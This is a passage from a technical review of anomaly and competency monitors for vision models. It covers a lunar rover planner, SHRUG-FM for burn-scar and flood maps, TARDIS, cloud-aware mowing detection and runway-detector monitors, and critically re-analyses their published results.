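Poor segmentation caused further errors. The Felzenszwalb algorithm divided the sign and park images strangely, and a segment that joins gravel to grass can get only one score. The *PaRCE* study compared a similar method with seven established ways of locating anomalies. It reached a pixel AUC of 0.98 on the Moon and 0.89 on the signs, the best or joint best in both, but only 0.74 in the park. To find 95% of the unfamiliar park pixels, it would also have marked 94% of the familiar ones. Another of the methods scored 0.92 in the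 park by training one network to imitate another's features on normal images and marking the places where the imitation failed. That method needs neither segments nor the downstream model. Pohland and Tomlin also suspect the segmentation is at fault and suggest replacing it with one suited to the task.

All these tests compare the maps with what was new in the image, not with the classifier's errors. For example, the classifier may still have been right about smooth lunar ground even though an astronaut was standing on it.

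### Driving around what is unfamiliar

A region map lets a system keep using an image that is only partly unfamiliar. Pohland and Tomlin (2024, last revised July 2025) built a planner that does this for a simulated lunar vehicle in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*.

The planner samples 128 sequences of speed and steering commands, each covering the next six seconds, and predicts the path that each would produce. It discards paths that leave the camera's view. If the whole-image score is below 0.8, it projects the remaining paths onto the region map and keeps a path $\tau$ only if

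$$\min_{r \in \tau} \hat\rho(r) \ge 0.8$$

where $r$ runs over the regions that the vehicle would cross. Of the paths left, it picks the one that makes the best progress towards the goal. If none are left, the vehicle backs up for a second and turns away from the unfamiliar area.

Taking the minimum of the regional scores along a path prevents a long stretch of familiar ground from offsetting the low score of one obstacle, such as a ladder. But the minimum is not the probability that the whole path is safe. If a path crosses five regions, each with an independent 90% chance of being safe, the path passes with a minimum of 90%, although the chance that all five are safe is 59%. The regional score also estimates familiarity, not safety, since familiar ground can be dangerous.

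Pohland and Tomlin compared six controllers in five scenarios, with ten runs of each. A run could include a collision and still reach the goal. Some figures in the published summary differ from the averages of the published results for the separate scenarios, and the table gives those averages in brackets.

| Information used | Response | Reached the goal | Had a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 70% |
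| Whole-image score | Back up and turn | 10% | 4% |
| Region map | Turn away | 90% (84%) | 10% (8%) |
| Region map | Choose another path | 88% (92%) | 8% (16%) |
| Both | Turn away | 88% (76%) | 2% (10%) |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% (92%) | 4% (14%) |

In both sets of figures, reacting to the whole-image score prevented nearly all collisions but left the vehicle unable to carry out its mission. Using the region map kept most of the safety benefit and let the vehicle carry out its mission. The ranking of the four controllers that used the map is less certain because it differs between the two sets.

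Two scenarios explain most of the difference. In one, the vehicle had to drive up to a habitat, an unfamiliar building. The controller with no monitor succeeded in all ten runs without a collision, so the anomaly was harmless, but the whole-image controller timed out every time. In the other, the vehicle had to pass between two sets of ladders. The controller that turned away from them using both scores never got through, while the planner that chose another path succeeded in nine of ten runs. That planner did worse when it had to go around the ladders, colliding in five of ten runs.

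The comparison favors the monitor because the planner without it chose paths only by heading and distance to the goal, so the region map served as the vehicle's only obstacle detector. A depth camera might have prevented many of the same collisions. The experiment also measured only collisions, not the classifier's errors.

Some collisions happened because the camera had a narrow view and the planner had no memory, so a ladder no longer affected the chosen path once it left the frame. Pohland and Tomlin propose storing the scores of nearby regions. *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2025), a University of Washington dissertation, addresses a related limit of local maps by using sparse long-range sensor data to avoid distant obstacles earlier.

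### When an anomaly elsewhere can be ignored

The planner ignores an astronaut who is not in the vehicle's path. Deciding which anomalies are relevant takes knowledge of the task, which an anomaly score doesn't contain. Mantegazza and colleagues give the example of screws on a floor, which could puncture a robot's inflated tyres but don't matter to a drone. A robot patrolling for intruders should report anything new, even if it isn't dangerous.

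In a follow-up, *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to score known anomalies higher than normal frames, and found that even a few examples helped considerably. Their 16 kinds of anomaly included hazards such as puddles and harmless things such as hanging cellophane. They treated all 16 as a single class, so the training did not teach the detector to score a puddle above cellophane. Training only on the hazards might make the score more relevant to one robot, but would also make it less general.

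Even when only one region matters, an anomaly outside it can change the model's output inside it. How far its influence can reach depends on the network's receptive field, the area of the input that affects one output. For a stack of layers with window widths $k_l$ and step sizes $s_l$, the width of this area is

$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

The patch detector of Wellhausen and colleagues has three layers with windows 5 pixels wide. A layer with a window of 2 follows each of the first two and halves the resolution. Each output therefore depends on an image window 1 + 4 + 1 + 8 + 2 + 16 = 32 pixels wide, the size of their training patches. An anomaly outside that window can't change the output at its centre, so it is safe to ignore when computing that output.

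There is no such guarantee for many downstream models. A classifier that gives one label to the whole image can use any part of it. A segmentation model with a wide receptive field might find the edge of a road partly from the grass beside it, so snow on the grass could move the predicted edge even when the road is clear. Preprocessing can also make one part of an image affect another. Mantegazza and colleagues rescale each frame to zero mean and unit variance before cutting it into patches, so a bright lamp in one corner changes the values in every patch.

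The monitor could check this by replacing the anomalous region with several plausible normal fillings and rerunning the downstream model on each. If the model's output changes in the region that matters, the model is using the anomaly as context, and the monitor should reject that output too. This applies the perturbation method to the model's output instead of its competency score. It requires an extra run for each filling, and an output that stays the same may still be wrong.

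### Anomalies with no location

A region map doesn't help when the problem affects the whole image, as with overexposure or noise. In *PaRCE*, Pohland and Tomlin tested such changes by altering brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation by 21 amounts each and grouping the settings by the classifier's accuracy. This test comes closer to measuring error prediction than the tests on unfamiliar objects did. The whole-image score separated high-accuracy settings from low-accuracy ones with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87, better than any of the 11 other methods. But a threshold that caught 95% of the images from low-accuracy settings would also have rejected 68% to 77% of those from high-accuracy settings.

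Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, try to identify the cause of a low competency score by generating a similar image with a high score. The simplest way is to pass the image through the autoencoder, which tends to return something closer to its training data. For example, it darkens an overexposed sign and removes an astronaut from a picture of the Moon.

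The researchers gave a language model, LLaMA 3.2, images with six known causes of low competency and asked it for the cause. It was right about 19% of the time with the original image alone, and 29 to 37% of the time when it also had the altered one. Most of the gain was on images where the cause was noise. Even with the altered image, it identified a brightness problem in only 7 to 21% of cases. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples raised its accuracy to 98% or more without any altered image, so the altered images are of little use where such training is possible. The fine-tuned model was tested only on the same six causes, so its accuracy on a new kind of fault is unknown.

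Another method in the same study changes the pixels directly to raise the score. On the sign images, it pushed 98% of the low scores above the threshold with an average perceptual distance of 0.01, compared with 0.49 for the autoencoder's versions. Many of these images looked almost the same as before and still had the original fault. Pohland and Tomlin treat this as a reason not to use the method for explanations. Someone with access to the networks could probably also use it to get a bad image past the monitor with a change that nobody would notice.

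## Burn-scar maps and whether anomaly scores predict their errors

Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues compared their anomaly score with the downstream model's errors, whereas most of the tests described so far compared a score with whatever was new or cloudy in the image. Their monitor, SHRUG-FM, is designed to predict which maps of burn scars, floods and landslides are bad, meaning an F1 score below 0.6 (0.5 for landslides). The 2025 version reported results for burn scars, and the 2026 version added floods and landslides.

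The maps come from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a huge collection of images and then adapted to many tasks. The pretrained part, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called its embedding. A decoder trained for one task then turns the encoder's output into a map. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) found that none of 63 accessible models came with an estimate of its own uncertainty, so users usually get no warning of errors. It recommends flagging images whose embeddings are far from those of the training data. SHRUG-FM uses this distance as one of its three signals.

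### Three signals

The first signal describes the place, because Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues considered raw pixels too numerous and not very informative. They look up properties of the location such as elevation, slope and snow cover, and rank each against the pretraining locations. With $\phi_j(x)$ for property $j$ and $F_j(v)$ for the share of pretraining images with a value of at most $v$, the score is

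$$u_j(x) = F_j(\phi_j(x))$$

A location higher than 99% of the pretraining locations gets an elevation score of 0.99. Another score measures how densely the pretraining images cover the surrounding region. None of these scores depends on the image itself, so a clear image and an overcast image of the same hill get the same scores.

The second signal measures how far the embedding $e(x)$ is from those of the pretraining images. Storing all of those embeddings would be impractical, so the team groups them into 64 clusters and keeps each cluster's centre $\mu_c$ and the average distance $\bar d_c$ of its members from that centre. For the nearest centre $c$, the distance score is

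$$u_{\text{dist}}(x) = \frac{\lVert e(x)-\mu_c\rVert}{\bar d_c}$$

A score of 3 means that the image is three times as far from the centre as the cluster's average member. A second score, the nearest centroid distance deficit (NCDD), compares the distance $d_c$ to the nearest centre with the distances $d_j$ to all the others:

$$\text{NCDD}(x) = \sum_{j\neq c}\big(d_j(x)-d_c(x)\big)$$

NCDD is high for an image that clearly belongs to one cluster and near zero for an image about equally far from every cluster centre, so a low value is the warning sign.

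For the third signal, the team trains several decoders on the same task (an ensemble) and measures their uncertainty. With $p_i$ for decoder $i$'s probability that a pixel is burned, $\bar p$ for the average over $N$ decoders and $H$ for entropy, the mutual information is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the combined answer, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual decoders. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the decoders.

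| Decoders' probability of "burned" | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All 95% | 0.20 | 0 |
| All 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 0.20 | 0.49 |

SHRUG-FM uses both quantities. Both are low in the first row, so neither flags an error that all the decoders make with confidence. To get one number per image for each quantity, SHRUG-FM averages it over the pixels that might be burned according to the ensemble, for example those with $\bar p$ of at least 10%. A scar that every decoder confidently misses is outside this region, so it doesn't affect either average.

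### One image through the decision tree

A decision tree with at most three levels of tests combines the signals. The team trains it on images whose correct maps are known, so it learns which signal values went with bad maps. They kept the tree small so that users can see why it rejected a map.

The published example tree for burn scars has two tests. If an image's embedding is 200 units from the nearest centre and an average of 500 units from the other 63, its NCDD is 63 × (500 − 200) = 18,900. This is above the tree's threshold of 14,785, so the image goes on to the second test. If the nearest centre were 300 units away instead, the NCDD would be 12,600, which is below the threshold, and the tree would predict failure regardless of the decoders' outputs.

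The second test compares the average mutual information over the region with a threshold of 0.36. If the decoders split as in the last row of the table over 80% of the region and agree elsewhere, the average is 0.40 and the tree predicts failure. If they split over 60%, the average is 0.30 and the tree accepts the map.

The example seems to use raw distances, although the published formula divides them by the size of each cluster. With that division, an NCDD of 14,785 would mean the other centres were on average 235 cluster radii further away than the nearest one.

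This tree is also atypical. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 30 times with different random seeds, and the burn-scar tree used NCDD in only 30% of the runs. It used mutual information in all of them, average entropy in 90% and the density of pretraining images in 53%.

### Which signals predicted bad maps

On the test images, 33% of the burn-scar maps, 21% of the flood maps and 53% of the landslide maps were bad. The table gives the AUC for telling bad maps from good ones when the tree could use only some of the signals.

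| Signals available | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, embedding and decoders | 0.791 | 0.725 | 0.654 |
| Embedding and decoders | 0.840 | 0.739 | 0.661 |
| Decoders only | 0.800 | 0.739 | 0.633 |
| Embedding only | 0.739 | 0.495 | 0.562 |
| Place only | 0.473 | 0.533 | 0.417 |

Most of the information that predicts errors comes from the decoders' uncertainty. Adding the embedding helped with burn scars and landslides but made no difference for floods, and adding the location lowered the AUC on all three tasks. The flood tree used the density of pretraining images in every run and did slightly worse than a tree without it, probably because it had learned a pattern that didn't hold in the test images.

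In a 2026 conference abstract, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues report that high novelty scores consistently occur where the model performs worse. That may be true across regions, but for individual flood maps the embedding predicted errors no better than chance. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) found a similar mismatch in a collection where most images were outliers but the classifier was still accurate.

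Elevation was related to burn-scar errors across the dataset, but it can fail as a test for a single image. In the 2025 version, the bad burn-scar maps clustered in the low-lying southeastern United States, where there were few pretraining images. Rejecting low-lying images first gave a failure rate of 32% among accepted maps, averaged over all levels of strictness, slightly better than the 34% for the ensemble's entropy. But a rule based on elevation would reject good maps of lowland along with bad ones, and in the 2026 tests a decision tree given only the location did slightly worse than chance on burn scars.

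### What rejection gains and costs

In the 2025 version, rejecting the half of the burn-scar images with the worst combined scores left a failure rate of 13% among the rest, compared with 19% using the ensemble's entropy alone and 35% using the embedding's NCDD. For the 2026 version with all three signals, the failure rate among accepted maps, again averaged over all levels of strictness, was 16% for burn scars, 11% for floods and 39% for landslides. Rejecting maps at random would result in rates of 33%, 21% and 53%, respectively.

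These averages don't show how often the monitor is wrong about a single map. The next table gives estimates of this for all three signals, based on their AUCs. The estimates assume that the scores of good and bad maps follow two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between their peaks.

| Per 100 maps | Rejected | Bad maps among the rejected | Failure rate among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
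| Burn scars | 43 | 24 | 16% |
| Floods | 41 | 14 | 12% |
| Landslides | 51 | 32 | 42% |

Rejecting maps by anomaly score would roughly halve the failure rate among the accepted burn-scar and flood maps. But about two in three of the rejected flood maps would be good, so whether a single map is accepted or rejected is weak evidence of its quality.

The tree's predictions are also coarse, because its three levels sort images into at most eight groups and every image in a group gets the same predicted chance of failure. ESA Φ-lab's *SHRUG-FM wins ‘Best Paper Award’ at the EarthVision 2026 workshop* (2026) describes raising a warning as a third response, besides accepting and rejecting. A warning would suit groups with a middling failure rate, but the published tests cover only acceptance and rejection.

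### Cloud cover

SHRUG-FM's results provide very little evidence about cloud. The makers of the burn-scar dataset had removed cloudy scenes by hand, the flood images had at most 10% cloud, and none of the signals measures cloud directly. The decoders might disagree about a cloudy patch, which would flag it. But if a cloud hid part of a scar and all the decoders confidently labelled that part unburned, those pixels would be left out of the average.

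*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 pretrained encoders on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud added. It measured how well the models' confidence identified wrong answers by taking the average failure rate among accepted answers and subtracting the lowest average possible at the same accuracy. The difference rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models were still so confident that a confidence-based monitor would have accepted nearly every answer.

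Two other findings by Lehmann and colleagues raise doubts about SHRUG-FM's better signals. Corruption such as cloud moved the embeddings of encoders pretrained on satellite images less than those of encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, but removed just as much of the information needed for the task. A cloudy image's embedding could therefore stay close to the pretraining data while its map got worse. Ensembles also didn't correct the models' overconfidence. Lehmann and colleagues didn't test mutual information as SHRUG-FM uses it, though, so the ensemble signal might do better than this result suggests.

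### Learning from unlabelled deployment images

Training SHRUG-FM's decision tree requires correct maps to identify which predicted maps were bad. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) presents TARDIS, which needs only images that the downstream model trained on and a batch of unlabelled images from deployment. TARDIS detects out-of-distribution (OOD) images but doesn't try to predict errors.

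TARDIS first estimates which deployment images are unfamiliar. It runs the training and deployment images through the downstream model and clusters them by the activations of one internal layer. It labels every image in a cluster "unfamiliar" if training images make up less than a set share of the cluster, such as a tenth, and "familiar" otherwise. Ekim and colleagues call these surrogate labels because the true labels are unavailable. TARDIS then trains a logistic regression to predict the labels from the activations, and uses it to score new images.

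The worldwide test of TARDIS used 500 training images, 1,200 deployment images and 360 clusters. Clusters therefore held fewer than five images on average, so one training image is usually enough for TARDIS to label a whole cluster familiar. Even if the deployment images came from the same distribution as the training images, a random group of three would contain only deployment images about 35% of the time, and TARDIS would label it unfamiliar. The regression may correct some of these mistakes, because clusters formed by chance have little in common.

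The team's 17 controlled tests could not have exposed this problem, because every deployment image in them was unfamiliar. For example, some images showed eastern Europe when the model had trained on western Europe, and others showed a disaster in a new place or a class of land use missing from the training data. In 13 of the tests, the AUC was not significantly different from that of a detector trained on the true labels. It ranged from 0.56 when the missing class was highways to 1.00 when it was sea and lakes.

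Ekim and colleagues report that TARDIS has average AUCs of 0.95 for missing classes and 0.98 for the other shifts, ahead of all five established methods they tried. However, their results for the separate tests average 0.88 and 0.95, which would put TARDIS behind four of the five methods on missing classes and about level with the best on the other shifts.

The worldwide test used a model that outlines farm fields. TARDIS most often flagged deserts and polar regions, which are unlike the farmland in the training data. The model may still be right in those regions, since a desert has few fields to outline. TARDIS takes 0.003 seconds per image, fast enough to screen mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics processor. The scenes had less than 10% cloud, so this test doesn't cover cloudy images either.

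The only comparison with the field model's errors used one data point per country. Ekim and colleagues compared the model's F1 score in each country with how lopsided the detector's scores were on that country's training images, expecting mixed scores to indicate poor performance. Lopsidedness explained 16% of the variation in F1 score ($R^2 = 0.16$). With 21 countries, a relation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Even a much stronger relation between countries would not show whether the map of a particular farm was right.

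### Uncertainty for each pixel

SHRUG-FM and TARDIS assess whole images, but the user of a partly cloudy map needs to know which pixels to distrust. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty scores for single pixels on maps of French crops and of forests around the world. The scores were weak at identifying misclassified pixels. Averaging them over each image of 128 by 128 pixels gave a much better measure of the quality of the whole map, perhaps because averaging evens out errors in individual scores.

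The simplest score, one minus the highest class probability, found wrong pixels best. Ensembles of five networks made the best maps, but disagreement among their members predicted errors poorly. This is in some tension with SHRUG-FM, whose best signals come from an ensemble, although SHRUG-FM averages over a region and also uses the decoders' own entropy. The type of network mattered more than the choice of score. On the crop maps, scores from transformers identified errors far better than scores from convolutional networks.

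Rey and colleagues also added random noise to individual fields, covering 17.5% of the pixels on average, and checked whether the scores could detect the noisy areas. Entropy detected them better than the simple score that had been best at finding errors.

Training on noisy images separated the two tasks further. At the mildest noise level, the overlap between predicted and true crop areas fell from 64.8% to 59.8% for a network trained on clean images. A network trained with the same noise reached 64.3%. But the uncertainty of networks trained this way hardly differed between noisy and clean pixels. That is mostly good for a monitor of errors, because the noise now barely reduced the overlap. The scores found noisy areas reliably only when the noise was much stronger than in training. Random noise is also a poor substitute for cloud, which is smooth and changes the brightness of whole areas.

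### Using a cloud score as an input

A monitor that rejects cloudy images also discards any information left in them. *Enhancing Mowing Event Detection by Mitigating Semi-Transparent Cloud Anomalies*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu (Tamkivi, 2025), instead builds the estimated probability of cloud into the downstream model. The model, from the Estonian company KappaZeta, detects mowing on Danish grassland from changes in satellite measurements of each field between April and October. Satellites pass over a field only every few days, so rejecting every doubtful image would leave long gaps in the measurements.

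Thin cloud is difficult because it can look like mowing. Both lower a standard measure of green vegetation, the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), which compares near-infrared with red light:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR}-\text{red}}{\text{NIR}+\text{red}}$$

If healthy grass reflects 40% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light, its NDVI is 0.78. A thin cloud that adds 10 percentage points to both lowers it to 0.54, even though the grass hasn't changed. People also find thin cloud hard to see in images, so the labels used to train cloud detectors contain mistakes. Later images make it easier to tell cloud from mowing, because NDVI returns to its old value in the next clear image after a cloud, but after mowing it takes time to recover as the grass grows back.

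Tamkivi's cloud detector therefore uses measurements from the days before and after each image. It is a logistic regression trained on grassland series in which people had marked the cloudy dates. On test fields it found 78% of the cloudy points, and 82% of its alarms were correct. About a tenth of its misses were at the very start or end of the season, where the earlier or later measurements are missing.

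Tamkivi then used the detector's probability of cloud, $A_i$ at time $i$, in three ways. The first changes the training loss, which measures how wrong the mowing model is. With $y_i$ for the true label, $p_i$ for the predicted probability of mowing and $\text{BCE}$ for the usual loss (binary cross-entropy), the new loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1+A_i)\,\text{BCE}(y_i,p_i)$$

Training penalises a mistake at a point that is certainly cloudy twice as heavily as the same mistake at a clear one, which discourages confident answers where cloud could be the cause. A variant penalises large network weights more heavily when a series is cloudy.

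The second way adds a layer to the network. One version multiplies the optical measurements by a factor that falls towards zero as the cloud probability passes a threshold $T$:

$$\sigma(A_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(A_i-T)}}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how sharply the factor falls. Another version passes the measurements through a narrow "bottleneck" layer, which should remove some of the noise, while the cloud probability skips that layer.

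The third way leaves the network alone and corrects its output. When $A_i$ is above the threshold, the simplest correction is

$$p_i' = p_i\,(1-\alpha A_i)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a mowing probability of 0.9 at a point with a cloud probability of 0.8 becomes 0.54. This is below the model's detection threshold of 0.6, so the event no longer counts as a detection. A more flexible correction groups the points by cloud probability and recalibrates each group separately.

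Tamkivi tested all of these, and the cloud probability as a plain extra input, on 119 fields where KappaZeta's staff had noted cloud problems.

| Use of the cloud probability | False-positive rate | Mowing missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.7% | 28.8% | 0.712 |
| Plain extra input | 28.3% | 33.3% | 0.722 |
| Loss: weighted errors | 13.2% | 22.5% | 0.844 |
| Loss: penalty on network weights | 23.8% | 22.4% | 0.814 |
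| Layer: scaled measurements | 28.6% | 26.3% | 0.778 |
| Layer: bottleneck | 22.2% | 29.3% | 0.784 |
| Output: simple correction | 38.1% | 31.6% | 0.722 |
| Output: recalibration by group | 29.5% | 28.4% | 0.757 |

Weighting the errors cut the false-positive rate by more than two-thirds and reduced the share of mowing missed. The plain extra input helped less. Tamkivi suggests that the network may treat a high cloud probability as evidence of mowing, since clouds and mowing look similar. The simple output correction, which is the closest to a monitor that rejects outputs, reduced false positives the least. It can only lower the probability of mowing, so it can't recover an event that the model missed.

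The gain on ordinary fields was much smaller, with F1 rising from 0.846 to 0.863 for the weighted loss. The 119 cloudy fields may exaggerate the benefit because staff had chosen them during quality checks, partly for the original model's false positives. Almost any change to the model would then look like an improvement on those fields.

This approach suits thin cloud over a field that the satellite photographs again a few days later. Thick cloud leaves nothing to interpret, and a burn-scar model that works from a single image has no other dates to use. The mowing model also doesn't flag cloudy fields. It outputs a probability for them as it does for any other field, so users still need a monitor to tell them which outputs to check.

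## Runway detection with three monitors in series

An aircraft on approach has to find the runway in the images it has, whereas a mowing model can use later satellite passes to tell thin cloud from cut grass. Dario and colleagues added three monitors to a runway detector, one each for the operational design domain (ODD), out-of-distribution (OOD) images and out-of-model-scope (OMS) outputs. They scored all three against the detector's errors, so the results show how much each monitor contributes.

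### The detector and its errors

In vision-based landing, a computer works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. The detector first draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the runway. Dario and colleagues took a general-purpose version of YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, and trained it further on runways.

The images came from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public collection. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. The team kept the 64% that showed the runway from a position and angle inside the ODD. They trained on 22 runways and used five others for validation, because images of the same runway are too similar to split at random. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, with one runway in each image.

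To decide whether a bounding box $A$ matches the true box $B$, they divided the area the two share by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Most studies accept an IoU (intersection over union) of 0.5, but this study required 0.7. On a runway ten pixels wide, a box of the right size has an IoU of 0.82 if it is shifted sideways by one pixel. A two-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.67, so the box counts as an error. This strictness is reasonable. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that errors of more than two pixels can put the position estimate off by hundreds of metres.

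An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that matched no runway. By this standard, 20.2% of the test images were errors. The published recall of 78.1% implies an error rate of at least 21.9%, so the team presumably calculated the two figures in slightly different ways.

### How the three monitors work

The ODD monitor applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from instruments such as GPS. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 m to 5.6 km), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the runway's direction. Roll, pitch and yaw have similar limits. The written ODD also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway, but LARD has no weather data, so the monitor can't check these conditions and doesn't reject an image because cloud hides half the runway.

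The OOD monitor calculates four numbers for the whole image: brightness, saturation, entropy (here, how evenly the pixel values are spread) and the amount of edges. To set the range for each number, the team fitted a curve to its values in the training images and cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers falls outside its range, without taking the detector into account.

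The OMS monitor applies the Outside-the-Box method to the detector's internal features. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) developed the method for classifiers in *Outside the Box*. It records the smallest and largest training value of each neuron in a late layer, separately for each class. In the paper's two-neuron example, training inputs from one class produce values from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. These ranges form a rectangle. If the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts values of 0.03 and 0.35, which lie inside the rectangle, and rejects 0.20 and 0.35. With more neurons, the rectangle becomes a box with more dimensions.

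A single box may contain a lot of empty space. If the training points form two separate groups, a box around both also covers the gap between them, and the monitor would accept an input that falls there. The method therefore sorts the points into clusters and gives each cluster its own box. With $\phi_i(x)$ for feature $i$ of input $x$, the box for cluster $c$ is

$$B_c = \prod_i \Big[\min_{x\in c}\phi_i(x),\ \max_{x\in c}\phi_i(x)\Big]$$

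and the monitor accepts an input if its features lie in at least one box. Boxes that are too tight cause false alarms just outside their edges, and boxes that are too loose let errors through.

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, adapted the method to object detectors by checking the features of each detected object instead of the whole image. They enlarged the boxes until they contained 95% of the features of familiar objects. The check is quick because it compares numbers with limits. On one set of driving images, it added 0.3 milliseconds to a detection time of 40.8 milliseconds. Dario and colleagues built their boxes from the last layer before the detector's output, using only correct detections.

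The three monitors run in series, and an output has to pass all three. The first two can reject an image before the detector runs, and the third checks what the detector produces.

### Results on ordinary images

The table gives each outcome as a share of all 2,212 images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
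| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors cut undetected errors from 20.2% of images to 10.5%. But they also rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of images, about 39% of those the detector got right.

Any monitor that rejects many images will catch some errors by chance, so halving the errors doesn't by itself show that the monitors work. Dario and colleagues don't compare their monitors with chance. The next table gives that comparison, using figures calculated from their published rates.

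| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Errors caught by rejecting as many at random | Error rate among rejected images | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 22.4% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 21.5% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 37.7% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 23.8% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together reject 40.8% of images and catch errors on 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would catch errors on 8.2%, so most of the apparent safety gain comes from the number of rejections. The error rate falls only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on accepted images, which means the detector is still wrong on more than one accepted image in six.

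The OOD monitor contributes almost nothing here. It rejected about 422 images, of which about 91 were errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 85. Many of the new airports evidently differed from the 22 training runways on these four measures, but the detector was hardly worse on them. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejects another 13% of all images, but the error rate among accepted images stays at about 17.6%.

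The ODD monitor did only slightly better, since the detector performed nearly as well outside the landing cone as inside it. Rejecting those images may still be justified, because nobody has shown that the whole system is safe outside its stated conditions. Only the OMS monitor rejected images on which the detector was much more likely than average to be wrong. On its own, it produced most of the fall in the error rate by rejecting about one image in ten.

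Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that caught errors independently would give a similar result. Separately, the three monitors caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. Independent monitors with those rates would catch about 51% together, and these three caught 48%.

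The box monitor also has a weakness that the totals don't show. It checks the features of detected objects, so it has nothing to check when the detector finds no runway. The published precision and recall imply that the detector drew about 90 boxes per 100 images, so at least 10 images in 100 had no box. Every image contained a runway, so each of these was an error. If the monitor accepts such images, as its design suggests, it cannot catch about half of the detector's errors.

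### Results on corrupted images

For a second test, Dario and colleagues altered all 2,212 images with brightness changes, defocus blur, frosted blur (as if through frosted glass), fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor can't detect these alterations because the aircraft's position stays the same. The table shows six of the 15 settings, with rejection rates and error rates among rejected images again calculated from the published results.

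| Corruption | Detector's error rate | OOD monitor: images rejected | OOD monitor: error rate among rejected | OMS monitor: images rejected | OMS monitor: error rate among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 81.0% | 29.4% | 15.1% | 43.7% |
| Defocus blur, large | 61.6% | 100% | 61.6% | 28.4% | 45.8% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 30.9% | 17.0% | 36.5% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 94.7% | 29.7% | 17.0% | 47.1% |
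| Noise, small | 31.9% | 99.8% | 32.0% | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 100% | 81.6% | 13.2% | 35.6% |

In severe fog, the OOD monitor rejected almost every image, although the detector was correct on about 71% of them. Only 1.2% of images were left as undetected errors, but switching the system off in fog would do about as well. The written ODD excludes fog, so by that standard the rejections were correct, and they enforced a condition that the ODD monitor couldn't check. By the OMS standard, about 70% of the rejections were false alarms.

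Medium frosted blur had the opposite result. The detector's error rate nearly doubled, but the OOD monitor rejected 19.4% of images, almost the same share as with no corruption. The blur barely changed the four statistics. The rejected images had a lower error rate than average (30.9% against 38.6%), so rejecting the same number at random would have caught more errors. The same was true in five other settings.

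Comparing rejections within a single setting is a somewhat unfair test of the OOD monitor, which is meant to separate corrupted images from clean ones. If half of the images are clean and half have strong noise, the detector is wrong on 51% of all images and on 72% of those the monitor rejects, so the monitor is useful. If severe fog replaces the noise, the figures are 25% and 28%, because the detector still works on most foggy images. The monitor's value depends on which corruptions occur and how much they harm this detector. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare in practice.

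The OMS monitor did well in fog but badly in noise. With strong noise, it caught less than 6% of the errors, and most of the outputs it rejected were correct. The missing boxes probably explain this. If noise makes the detector miss the runway, there is no box and the monitor has no features to examine. The few correct detections have unusual features, so the monitor can reject them.

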